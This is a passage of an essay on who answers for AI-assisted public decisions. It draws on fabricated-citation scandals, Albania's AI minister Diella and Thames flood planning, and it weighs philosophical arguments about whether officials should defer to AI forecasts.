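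The Department of Health and Human Services evidently did not check its references, even after the previous year's scandal. In May 2025 the Trump administration published a report on children's health from a commission led by the health secretary. At least 21 of its 522 footnotes linked to dead pages, and several of the studies it cited did not exist. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues", and a corrected version appeared within hours.

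### A football match that never took place

In October 2025 West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham, advised a local safety committee about a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The committee banned Maccabi's supporters from attending. The evidence included an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place, an error produced by Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

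The House of Commons home affairs committee demanded an account. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* (2026) reports that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee on 6 January, "We do not use AI." He said an officer had found nothing in the football intelligence systems and had "basically Googled" previous matches. Later that month he wrote to correct this, saying he had only recently learned about Copilot and had not meant to mislead Parliament.

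The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said that she had lost confidence in Guildford, but she could not dismiss him because that power has belonged to the elected police and crime commissioner since 2011. He retired before the end of January.

In August the IOPC (2026), which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. It had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. It stressed that an investigation does not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

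The advice probably had bigger problems than the invented match. Mahmood said confirmation bias had shaped the police's recommendation. The force had also claimed that hundreds of Maccabi supporters had targeted Muslim communities in Amsterdam and that up to 5,000 officers were needed to control the disorder. The Dutch authorities said these claims were exaggerated or inaccurate, and nobody has traced them to Copilot. If officers had already decided the supporters were dangerous, they would have had little reason to check a match that seemed to confirm it.

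### Who answers for Diella?

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister in September 2025 and promised it would free public tenders from corruption. Diella had begun as a chatbot that helped people use a government website. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or enabled a fraud, and Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports that they wondered whether it would be the programmer.

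Diella does not appear in the presidential decree that appointed the 16 other ministers. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* explains that an earlier decree appointing Rama also made him responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of a ministry of AI. The Albanian Government's list of ministers repeats this beside his name. Albania's constitution lets anyone eligible for parliament become a minister, but software is not eligible for parliament.

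Rama therefore answers for creating and running Diella. It is less clear who would be legally liable if Diella wrongly excluded a company from a tender. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, a September 2026 report in El País (Uruguay), states that the government never named a person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court to settle the matter.

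There may not be any such decisions yet. The head of Albania's procurement agency told journalists that the project was still in development and officials had only just finished the technical specifications. Rama has said that Diella doesn't make decisions and that "we decide for her", according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. If he is right, the public body that awards a contract should answer for it in the ordinary way.

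Human decision-making in procurement could become a formality. Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of the new procurement system, promises that people will still make the decisions. But in the speech it reproduces, Rama says that Diella will oversee the technical specifications, the price limits and the evaluation of bids. If officials received all three from Diella, they might have little left to decide, although they would still sign the contract.

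Rama has also argued that technology has no friends to favour, but the people who run it may. Prosecutors have charged the director of the agency that developed Diella with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. The investigation continues. According to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

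### Did the people who took the blame have control?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. She names this person after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the person takes the blame and so protects the system and the organisation that built it.

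One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, so the operators thought it was shut. They made serious mistakes and took much of the blame, but designers had given them a misleading instrument.

The people who take the blame are sometimes partly at fault. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the woman at the wheel, who was supposed to be watching the road but had been looking away, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, although it had much more control than she did and its engineers had built a car that failed to recognise a pedestrian crossing outside a marked crossing.

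Even where the AI Act doesn't apply, Article 26 suggests judging such cases by whether the person had the competence and training to notice the error, the authority to act on it and enough support to do the job. If she lacked any of these, whoever put her in that position should bear at least part of the blame.

The South African drafters could have caught the false references by checking all 67, which would have taken less than six hours at five minutes each. A quick spot check might have missed them. If six were false, an official who looked up five at random had about a 62% chance of finding nothing wrong. It seems fair to hold the drafters to account, unless they didn't have time to check. But disciplining only the drafters would leave out the people who chose to publish. Malatsi and the Cabinet could have asked whether anyone had checked the references, and Daily Maverick points out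 that Malatsi's signature is on the official notice.

In Birmingham, the IOPC is looking at several levels of the force. The middle column below summarises its allegations, which it has not proved.

| Person | Allegation | What they could probably have done |
|---|---|---|
| Staff member | Took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings | Looked up the match in West Ham's past fixtures |
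| Officer who led the briefing | Failed to ensure that it was accurate, and may have misrepresented some information | Asked for the source of each claim |
| Officer who oversaw the briefing | Failings in oversight, and a lack of balance about Maccabi's supporters | Sent the briefing back for checking |
| Officer who oversaw the operation | Lacked diligence and impartiality | Consulted Jewish communities more carefully |
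| Chief constable | Failed to make sure that the briefing received proper scrutiny | Ordered an independent check before the committee met |

The staff member is the most likely crumple zone, because they were the most junior person involved and used the tool. Looking up a football match takes no special skill, so they had some control. But the published allegations don't address who made Copilot available, what training staff received or whether the force had rules for using it. Without that information, we can't tell how much of the failure was due to one person's carelessness.

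Guildford doesn't fit Elish's description, because no automated system limited his control over his statement to MPs that his force didn't use AI. He may not have known about Copilot when he first spoke to them, but he could have found out before making that statement.

The flood ministry could easily create a crumple zone. Suppose a junior analyst condenses the model's output for the minister. She cannot see the supplier's code, has a day to finish, and has no authority to delay the briefing. Like the Los Angeles caseworkers who couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones, she will probably miss an error in a fluent, plausible result. If the ministry calls her its human oversight, it can blame her for mistakes but will have very little protection against them.

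### Errors that nobody can look up

These errors came to light while the people involved could still answer for them. The South African draft lasted 16 days. The plaintiffs in the American case sued three weeks after HHS published its notices. The truth about Copilot came out about 12 weeks after the police briefing, and the false citations in Newfoundland took about six months to come to light.

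A false citation is easy to expose because anyone with access to a library catalogue can check whether the article exists, and an opponent of the policy has a good reason to try. A projection for 2075 can't be checked against the outcome until then. We therefore can't infer much from the known scandals about how often AI systems make other kinds of mistake, and the absence of a scandal about long-range projections is not evidence that they are sound.

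Suppose the ministry's model projects that the sea at the port will rise by 4 millimetres a year, but the true rate is 8. After 50 years the water will have risen 40 centimetres instead of the projected 20. After five years the difference is 2 centimetres, and weather and currents can shift a single year's average by more than that. If yearly averages vary independently around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, the gap between the two rates reaches twice the standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, after about 14 years of readings. Even then, the readings would not reveal an error that affects only later decades, such as missing the collapse of an ice sheet.

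People can sometimes find faults in a long-range forecast before its outcome is known, if they can see how analysts produced it. In August 2012, in a case that did not involve AI, the British government awarded a contract of at least 13 years to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. Virgin, which had lost, challenged the award in court. While preparing to defend it, officials found serious errors in how the government had calculated the bidders' financial risk, including its treatment of inflation. The government cancelled the award seven weeks after announcing it and suspended three civil servants.

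An official review by Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior civil servant, followed in 2013. It recommended that every model that important government business depended on have a named senior owner, who would confirm that it was fit for purpose. Unlike most AI rules, this recommendation covers broad policy analysis, so the ministry's flood model should have such an owner whether or not it uses AI.

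But the railway errors came to light because a rival company stood to lose a lot of money and could afford lawyers. The residents of 2100 have nobody in that position. If the minister's opponents waited for tide gauge readings to show that the projection was wrong, the three-month deadline for challenging her decision in an English court would have passed more than a decade earlier.

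## How can responsibility be made to last as long as the consequences?

By the time tide gauges show that the flood barrier is too low, the minister will have left office, and somebody else will have to notice the problem and deal with it. Research on "meaningful human control" suggests what that person would need. The idea, which comes from debates about autonomous weapons, is that people should stay in control of an automated system and so stay morally responsible for what it does. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into design rules for AI systems in general. One rule is that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability to control what happens. That ability includes skill, information, tools and time.

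They give the example of a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on an AI system's recommendations. Like the minister who reads the ranking in the car, she has authority but not the ability to use it well.

The rule makes more sense as an instruction to whoever designs that minister's job than as an excuse for her. Someone who knows nothing about floods has little ability to control them, so the job's designers should give her hydrologists and enough time, or give the decision to somebody who has both. If she turns the hydrologists away, she is responsible for that.

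In 2060 she will have no authority over the barrier and no ability to change it. She will still be responsible for how she chose the height, but not for what the ministry does about the barrier that year. That responsibility has to belong to someone in office at the time, and whoever assigns it must also provide the power and means to carry it out. An engineer who must keep the city dry but can't get money for repairs is a convenient person to blame, because she has more responsibility than authority.

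### Approval before use

Green found that policies on human oversight mostly rest on untested assumptions. He proposes moving much of the responsibility from the person using the software to the institution that adopts it. This approach, which he calls institutional oversight, has two stages.

The agency must first justify the system in writing. Green thinks governments should ban some uses, and he cites campaigns against predictive policing and police face recognition. For other uses, whether a system is justified depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness here means that the algorithm has passed rigorous tests and that outsiders can inspect its code and data. Decisions with higher stakes require stronger evidence.

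| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

The ministry would do better to classify the parts of the decision about the barrier's height separately. Taken as a whole, the decision needs a great deal of discretion and relies on projections for 2100 that nobody can rigorously test, so a strict reading would leave all of it to people. But estimating how far a storm surge will travel up the estuary needs little discretion, and engineers can test the estimates against past storms. Weighing the port against the village needs much more discretion. Green similarly writes that machine learning may suit pure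 predictions but not decisions that balance predictions against other factors.

If the agency wants people and an algorithm to work together, it must also show that they do this well. Green proposes that, before the agency adopts the system, researchers run experiments with lay people, which are quick and cheap, and then with practitioners. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for instance by recording when they overrule it.

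In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report, and the agency cannot use the algorithm without their approval. For local governments, Green's model is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. It requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology, and the council discusses their published reports at an open meeting. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the American procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule takes account of them.

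Parts of this arrangement already exist, but the full combination is still a proposal. In 2022, Green found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before adopting the algorithms. The proposal's main attraction is that after a failure, people would ask why the ministry's leaders adopted the algorithm, as well as why a junior analyst missed an error.

For a flood barrier, the main weakness is that the committee gives its approval only once. By 2030, the supplier may have rewritten the model and sea conditions may have changed. Approval could lapse every five years, or whenever the supplier changes the model substantially. But each renewal would also give busy committee members another long report, which they may approve without reading.

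### A commissioner for future generations

Even with a well-tested model, nobody has the job of speaking up for the residents of 2100. Wales created such a job in its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. A Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies, reviews their work and makes recommendations, which they must follow unless they have a good reason not to. The commissioner cannot veto a decision or fine anyone.

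In Bovens's terms, the Commissioner is part of a forum. He would have no authority to choose the height of a barrier, so he wouldn't be responsible for it.

The results after ten years are modest. Audit Wales' *No time to lose* examined how public bodies had applied the Act over the previous five years. According to Audit Wales, the Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, saw good examples but concluded that the Act "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended". The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, Derek Walker, published his own assessment, *Future Generations Report 2025*, which drew on two formal reviews. It described cuts to preventive health spending, the kind of spending the Act was supposed to protect, as "an act of collective self-sabotage", according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*.

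The Welsh Government's *Wellbeing of Wales Report 2025* is slightly more positive. Half of its 20 assessments of progress towards national milestones showed improvement since 2015. Some of those measures would probably have improved anyway, so the assessments don't show what the Act achieved.

Giving a commissioner more power may not help. In a chapter of *The Long View*, the collection edited by Cargill and John, the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill note that Israel's commissioner for future generations lasted from 2001 to 2006 and Hungary's from 2008 to 2012. They infer that bodies with a veto or similar powers are currently too partisan to survive a change of government. Two cases are thin evidence, but together with the Welsh experience they suggest that ministers ignore a commissioner who has little power and abolish the office if it has a lot.

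### Rewards that arrive decades later

John and MacAskill also propose giving decision-makers a personal stake in the distant future. They imagine a second chamber of parliament, chosen by lot, that represents future generations. Under their "backwards pensioning" scheme, somebody would assess what the chamber achieved decades after its members leave and adjust the members' pensions to match.

The assessment could use targets that the chamber and an independent research institute had agreed on. Alternatively, the members serving at the time of the assessment could judge their predecessors. They would have a reason to judge carefully, because a later chamber would judge them too. John and MacAskill suggest an age limit so that most members live long enough to collect their reward.

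Suppose the government tried a crude version with the flood minister, promising her an extra £200,000 in 30 years if nothing had overtopped the barrier by then. Her chance of losing the money would be about 3% if the barrier had a 1 in 1,000 chance of overtopping each year, and about 26% with the cheap barrier, which has a 1 in 100 chance. Building the cheap one would therefore cost her 23% of £200,000 on average, or £46,000. If she discounts the future at 3% a year, that is worth about £19,000 to her today.

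This is a real incentive but a poor way to judge her. Three in four ministers who built the cheap barrier would still collect the full amount, and a few careful ones would lose everything because of a freak storm. She would also have a reason to build far too high, since taxpayers would pay for the extra concrete. A later chamber that examined her reasons could allow for luck, but its verdict would depend on the politics of the 2050s. Any government before then could also cancel the scheme. John and MacAskill call their proposal speculative and describe no country that has tried it.

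### Duties that pass to the next holder

A simpler arrangement attaches the duty to a post or an organisation, so that successors inherit it. Responsibility for London's flood defences works partly like this. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary* gives the owners of defences downstream of the Thames Barrier until 2040 to raise or adapt them, and owners upstream until 2050. It names no individuals, so the deadlines still apply when an official retires.

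Some owners of Thames flood defences may have a duty to build a wall they cannot afford. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) quotes Baroness Brown, who chaired an advisory group on the defences, as saying that the Environment Agency is responsible for only 12% of more than 3,000 of them. London's safety therefore depends on the owners of over 2,600 others.

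Organisations can disappear too. The US Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which John and MacAskill credit with 750 studies between 1972 and 1995.

An official who inherits a decision may feel no need to defend it. To give each successor a decision of her own to answer for, a ministry could ask her to state in writing, within six months of taking the post, whether she accepts the existing plan or wants to reopen it.

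### Adaptive planning on the Thames

These arrangements work better if later officials still have something to decide. Adaptive planning makes this possible by dividing a long-term decision into stages. Planners choose what to do now, keep several later options open, and agree in advance what they will measure and which readings will require action.

Such a reading is called a trigger point. Suppose the minister's barrier will stop meeting its safety standard once the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and engineers need 15 years to make it higher. If the sea is rising by 8 millimetres a year, it will rise another 12 centimetres while they work, so they have to start at 38 centimetres. The sea would reach that level in about 48 years. At 4 millimetres a year it would take 95 years. The minister doesn't have to know which rate is right when she signs. She does have to pay for the gauges and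 make sure that somebody must act on them. (A collapsing ice sheet could still raise the sea faster than the 15 years of work allow for.)

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency and its partners published in 2012, is a real example. It covers hundreds of kilometres of walls and embankments, as well as the Thames Barrier, whose movable gates close off the river during dangerous tides. According to the IET's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding*, these defences protect more than 1.4 million people and £321 billion of property.

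In 2012, planners set out several options for replacing the Thames Barrier and a deadline for choosing one. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) explains that every five years the Agency checks whether the estuary has changed as projected and takes account of new science and policy. Every ten years it updates the plan.

The first of these checks found that the sea had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than projected, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). After the ten-year review, the Agency changed two of the main deadlines, as its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records.

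| Task | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Thames Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the future of the Thames Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option in place | 2070 | 2070 |

*Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains why the 2070 date stayed the same while another moved. Sea levels were rising at about the rate the planners had expected. But the Agency was closing the Thames Barrier more often, which suggested raising the walls upstream earlier. With higher walls, it can leave the gates open during smaller surges.

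On 6 August 2026 the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to the plan's web page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Later that month the Financial Times reported that London might need the new barrier up to 20 years early, according to РИА Новости's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026). 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений* reports that unnamed officials said heavy use had worn out the gates and hindered repairs, so the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The officials expected 50 closures a year by 2035.

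The Agency's own guidance is to close the gates no more than 50 times a year, according to e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*. If the officials are right, London will reach that limit five years before the 2040 deadline for choosing a replacement. A choice in 2040 would then leave as little as ten years to design and build it. That looks tight, because a much smaller barrier at Bridgwater in Somerset, conceived in early 2014, is still under construction, according to The Construction Index's *Stemming the rising tide* (2026). If the forecast of closures holds, the Agency should probably let the trigger override the 2040 deadline and choose earlier.

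The plan has still made it easier to hold people to account. The planners of 2012 could not have proved that the Thames Barrier would last until 2070, but within four years anyone could compare their sea-level projection with the measurements. The officials who revised the plan in 2023 can explain today why they kept 2070, and those in charge in 2040 will have to defend their own choice in light of the gates' repair records. Each group answers for a recent judgement, based on evidence that critics can examine, while most of its members are still alive.

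Staged decisions also make it easier to put things off, because there is always another review in five years. Firm deadlines help only if somebody pays for the work, and the IET put the cost of the whole plan at £16 billion. Some decisions can't be split into stages, such as building over the salt marsh, which the ministry couldn't reverse at a later review.

### The barrier from question to review

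The flood ministry could combine these arrangements into one procedure, which starts before anyone runs the model. The minister publishes the question, which is "how should the city live with a rising sea?" rather than "how high should the barrier be?" She also publishes what she most wants to protect and the options she wants compared, including moving the port. Opposition members and the villagers outside the barrier can add options and name the discount rates they want to see. Parliament's committee also approves the use of the model, based on evidence that officials can catch its errors.

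The AI system then reports how each option performs under each set of assumptions, instead of producing a single ranking. Officials check the summary against the full output to make sure a reporting cutoff hasn't left out anything important.

A second team challenges the results, looking for missing options as well as mistakes. Its members should work from different data where they can and write down their main findings before they see the AI system's. A practice briefing with planted errors, as suggested earlier for officials, would show beforehand how well the team notices mistakes.

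The minister makes the decision and records which advice she accepted, which she rejected, her reasons for each choice, and what evidence would change her mind. The form she uses should require as much explanation for accepting advice as for rejecting it.

Next, the ministry archives the model version, the inputs, the prompts, the forecasts and the second team's objections. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want investigators to be able to trace any consequence of a system back to the human decisions behind it, which they call a backward link. The six months of logs that the EU's AI Act requires would be useless for investigating a flood in 2075. The archive also lets reviewers check whether an error came from the model or its inputs. If the sea in 2046 is higher than forecast, they can rerun the old model with the actual emissions. If the model then gives the correct sea level, it was sound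 and the assumption about emissions was wrong.

Preserving the model and its outputs may be hard, because suppliers withdraw language models within a few years and old software often won't run on new machines. The ministry should keep the outputs as plain text and tables, and its contract should require the supplier to deposit a working copy of the model.

Finally, the minister sets the review dates and trigger points, and names the post that will be responsible for the decision after her and its first holder. That person needs a monitoring budget, access to the archive and the right to bring the decision back to parliament, because otherwise they would have more responsibility than authority.

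People have tried some of these steps, but nobody seems to have tested all of them together.

| Step | What supports it | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Set the question and values first | Proposal; experiments support giving one's own answer before seeing AI advice | Weeks of argument |
| Ask for conditional results | Analysts already do this; its effect on ministers is unclear | More to read |
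| Have a second team challenge them | Common in engineering; unproven for AI forecasts over decades | Salaries and delay |
| Record reasons | Courts already require reasons for many decisions; experiments on answering for one's method give mixed results | Stock phrases |
| Archive the model and forecasts | Proposal, though Finland's Committee for the Future published its AI transcripts | Keeping old software usable |
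| Set review dates and triggers | In use on the Thames since 2012 | Monitoring, and a temptation to wait |
| Name a successor | Proposal; the duties on the Thames belong to organisations | A post that someone must keep funding |

The second team is probably the most expensive step at the start. Five people working for six months at £10,000 a month each would cost £300,000. Delay could cost much more. The 40% chance of a serious flood by 2060 is about 1.5% a year, so if such a flood would do £1 billion of damage, another six months without protection would cost the city £7.5 million on average. If construction has to wait, the challenge is worth making only if it has at least an 8% chance of preventing a £100 million mistake. If other work can continue, the threshold falls to 0.3%.

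Work may sometimes be able to continue during a review, as it did on the barrier at Bridgwater, which will cost £249 million and has a design life of 100 years. In late 2025 the Environment Agency began reviewing the design to control costs, and the engineers cut the height of the towers from about 25 metres to 15 while construction of the foundations continued. The reviewers could not change the standard of protection or reduce the scope for adapting the barrier later. But the review was not independent, because the Agency and its main contractor both took part, and the decision to build a barrier had already been made. The flood ministry could survey the riverbed while the second team works, but it shouldn't pour concrete until the minister has chosen between building a barrier and moving the port.

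The full procedure would be far too burdensome for the ministry's hundreds of small schemes each year. For those, the ministry could approve the system once, archive everything automatically and send a random sample to a second team.

No procedure can bind a later parliament, which could cancel the reviews or leave the successor's post empty. As an inexpensive safeguard, the ministry could deposit copies of the archive with universities and the national library when the minister signs. If the official reviews stopped in 2050, a journalist or a rival engineer could still compare the forecasts with tide gauge readings.

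## Should people still decide if AI judges long-range consequences better?

The flood ministry's procedure leaves the final choice to the minister, however good the AI system's advice is. That is easy to defend at present, because the contests in which AI has caught up with the best forecasters cover only months, and nobody has shown that any system judges the next century better than people do. If somebody did show this, the minister would probably make the city worse off each time she overruled the system, and most of the people harmed couldn't object because they wouldn't have been born yet.

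### The case for deferring

Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* presents the argument for deferring to AI on long-range consequences, then rejects it. According to this argument, people care more about a victim they can identify than about a statistic, give less weight to later generations, and struggle to cooperate on problems such as pandemics. If an algorithm handles these problems better, "refusing to defer starts to look like negligence".

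The essay gives no evidence for these human weaknesses, but other researchers have found some. In a 1992 survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, people offered similar amounts to save very different numbers of birds from drowning in oil ponds: an average of $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Elections add to the problem. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) estimated that $1 spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage, but found that American voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster and not for preparedness spending. A minister who wants to be re-elected therefore has a reason to spend on relief rather than preparedness. An AI system doesn't stand for election, though it can still pick up short-sightedness from its data or from whoever sets its aims.

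If the minister follows the system except when she disagrees with it, she can lose the whole benefit of having it. Suppose the system is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, she is right on 60%, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 decisions they will disagree about 44 times, and the system will be right in about 32 of those cases. If she always overrules it when they disagree, she will be right about 60 times, the same as without the system, compared with 80 if she never overrules it. She can do better than 80 only by picking out disagreements in which she is more likely to be right, and the Los Angeles caseworkers who couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones show how hard that is.

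The minister also has no personal right to make her own mistakes here, as she might when choosing a career, because she holds her power for other people's benefit. A doctor who ignored a more accurate test because she preferred her own judgement would fail her patient.

Cosmos Institute answers with Adam Smith's moral psychology. Smith thought people learn to judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. On this view, people who ask a machine for the verdict instead lose the practice that makes them capable of judging. Smith also thought that concern for strangers grows out of concern for family and neighbours, so the essay treats attachment to particular people as a way of learning morality rather than a bias to correct. This may explain how the minister came to care about the residents of 2100, but it doesn't show that she gives them enough weight. A tenant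 whose home floods in 2100 would also have little reason to accept the loss for the sake of the minister's moral development, since the minister could practise on less important decisions.

### When would the system's advice be binding?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a more precise basis for deference in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Under his "normal justification thesis", one party normally has authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons she already has by following that party's directives than by working out for herself what those reasons require. The minister already has reasons to protect the residents, to spend taxpayers' money carefully and to treat the village outside the barrier fairly. If she would act on those reasons better by following the system's directives, then on Raz's account they bind her.

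According to Raz, a binding directive replaces the decision-maker's own assessment of the matter. She shouldn't weigh it as one more consideration, because then she would follow it only when she already agreed, and would again be right 60 times in 100.

Raz still lets the minister reject clear mistakes, which he distinguishes from large ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which is a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only by a tiny amount. A total that is wrong by thousands may look fine until somebody repeats the sum. Similarly, she could reject a design that put the barrier upstream of the city it was supposed to protect, because she can see that error without modelling a storm. But she couldn't reject an 8-metre barrier merely because it seemed too high.

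Raz's account also limits the system's authority. Authority depends on the subject and on the person, so an experienced hydrologist may have less reason to obey the system than a new minister does. The system could have authority over storm-surge heights but not over how to weigh the port against the village. Raz also accepts that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Choosing whom to marry is an obvious example. It is harder to say whether moving a community's port is such a matter, partly because the people who decide aren't the ones who will live with most of the results.

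*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) suggests that Raz meant all authority to have this basic structure, including that of parents, governments and experts. If so, the expert who tells the minister what to believe and the ruler who tells her what to do have authority for the same kind of reason. Critics of deference think that knowing more does not by itself give someone the right to rule.

### "What makes you boss?"

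In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at finding them. But he denies that this gives those people a right to rule, and he calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

He requires political power to be justifiable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are. Suppose someone proposed giving university graduates extra votes. Even if education improves political judgement, graduates might share a hidden bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good. Other citizens can reasonably object on that ground without being able to name the bias. The same objection applies to AI systems, because every copy of a system can share the same flaw. The villagers could reasonably refuse to be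 ruled by the flood model without first finding an error in it.

Results still matter to Estlund, who argues that democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would. His objection rules out letting a system take over because it decides better, but an elected parliament could still choose to use such a system.

*Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that even when power serves good purposes by good methods, the people who exercise it must have the authority to do so, or the community no longer governs itself. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) adds that showing a decision was right on its merits doesn't show that whoever made it was entitled to make it. It also explains that the comparison with doctors is imperfect because the conditions that let patients rely on doctors without checking every decision are often missing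 when companies and agencies use computer systems to exercise power. Those conditions are evidence that treatments work, good reason to trust the profession, and a shared interest in the patient's recovery.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher applies Estlund's worry to government by algorithm, which he calls "algocracy". He argues that the legitimacy of public decisions depends partly on whether people can take part in making them and understand how they were made. A system whose reasoning nobody can follow may therefore undermine legitimacy even while it improves results. Good results make the threat worse, because they give officials a reason to keep expanding the system's role. Danaher considers two responses and is pessimistic about both. Resisting such systems would mean giving up real benefits, and accommodating them by helping people understand them may fail as the systems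 grow more complex.

If opacity alone is the problem, Danaher's objection also applies to human governments. Few voters can follow a ministry's engineering calculations, and nobody can inspect a minister's motives, but voters can remove the minister. The objection is therefore strongest against a system that people can neither understand nor replace. Parliaments already deliberately protect one kind of institution from elected politicians, even though few voters understand it.

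### The precedent of central banks

Independent central banks set interest rates without asking ministers for permission. The usual reason for this is time inconsistency, which the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan that is best today can stop being best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

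One of their examples is about floods, illustrated here with invented figures. Houses on a flood plain would be worth £50 million to their owners but would suffer £120 million of flood damage. Walls that prevented the damage would cost taxpayers £80 million. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, so the government announces that it will never pay for walls. But once the houses exist, spending £80 million to save £120 million is sensible. Builders foresee this and build, and society ends up £30 million worse off. The government forecast everything correctly and made the best choice at each stage, but to prevent the loss it needed a ban on building that it couldn't easily lift.

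Inflation raises the same difficulty. A simple version of the model, which Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983, gives the government's cost as

cost = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation above the target, in percentage points, and πᵉ is the π people expected when they agreed their wages. Inflation does harm, but unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper for a while, so firms hire more people. b measures how much the government values the extra jobs. If b is 4, the possible losses are as follows.

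| People expect | Government chooses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | −8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 |

A government that promises zero inflation is tempted to break its promise, because if workers believe it, raising inflation to 4 lowers the government's loss from 0 to −8. Workers know this and expect 4. The government then chooses 4, because its loss is 8 instead of the 16 it would face at zero inflation, and the country gets inflation without the extra jobs.

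Giving unelected officials control of interest rates, as Britain did in 1997, makes a promise of low inflation easier to believe. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no noticeable loss of growth or employment. This correlation doesn't prove that independence lowers inflation, since voters who hate inflation may demand both.

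The Bank of England remains subject to human checks, and some of them could apply to an AI system.

| Check | At the Bank of England | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The government sets a 2% inflation target | Possible if officials can state the goal and measure success |
| Appointment | The government chooses the governor for a fixed term | Parliament could approve one version for a fixed term |
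| Reporting | The governor must write an open letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point | The system can draft reports, but a named official would have to vouch for them |
| Repeal | Parliament can change the law | Possible only if people can still do the work without the system |

The comparison fails because the mandates differ. A central bank has one main target and learns within a few years whether it has hit it, while a flood barrier serves several conflicting aims and its results take decades. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should delegate to independent bodies only when they can state a clear goal that society broadly shares, and should not leave them major choices about values or who gains and who loses. Choosing between the port and the village fails this test. A narrower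 task might pass it, such as confirming that the sea has reached a trigger point and releasing money that parliament has already approved for raising the barrier. Later governments will be tempted to spend that money on something else, which is the kind of temptation Kydland and Prescott described.

The precedent is also a better argument for independence than for superior intelligence. Time inconsistency arises even when governments forecast perfectly, so a better forecaster wouldn't cure it. A board of human engineers could release the money as reliably as software. An AI system would make the promise more credible only if ministers couldn't quietly change its settings. But the harder the system is to change, the harder it is to correct. Britain deals with this conflict by letting the Treasury give the Bank orders in extreme economic circumstances, but the orders are made public and need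 Parliament's approval to stay in force. The European Central Bank is much harder to override because its independence rests on a treaty that every member state would have to agree to change.

### How much to hand over

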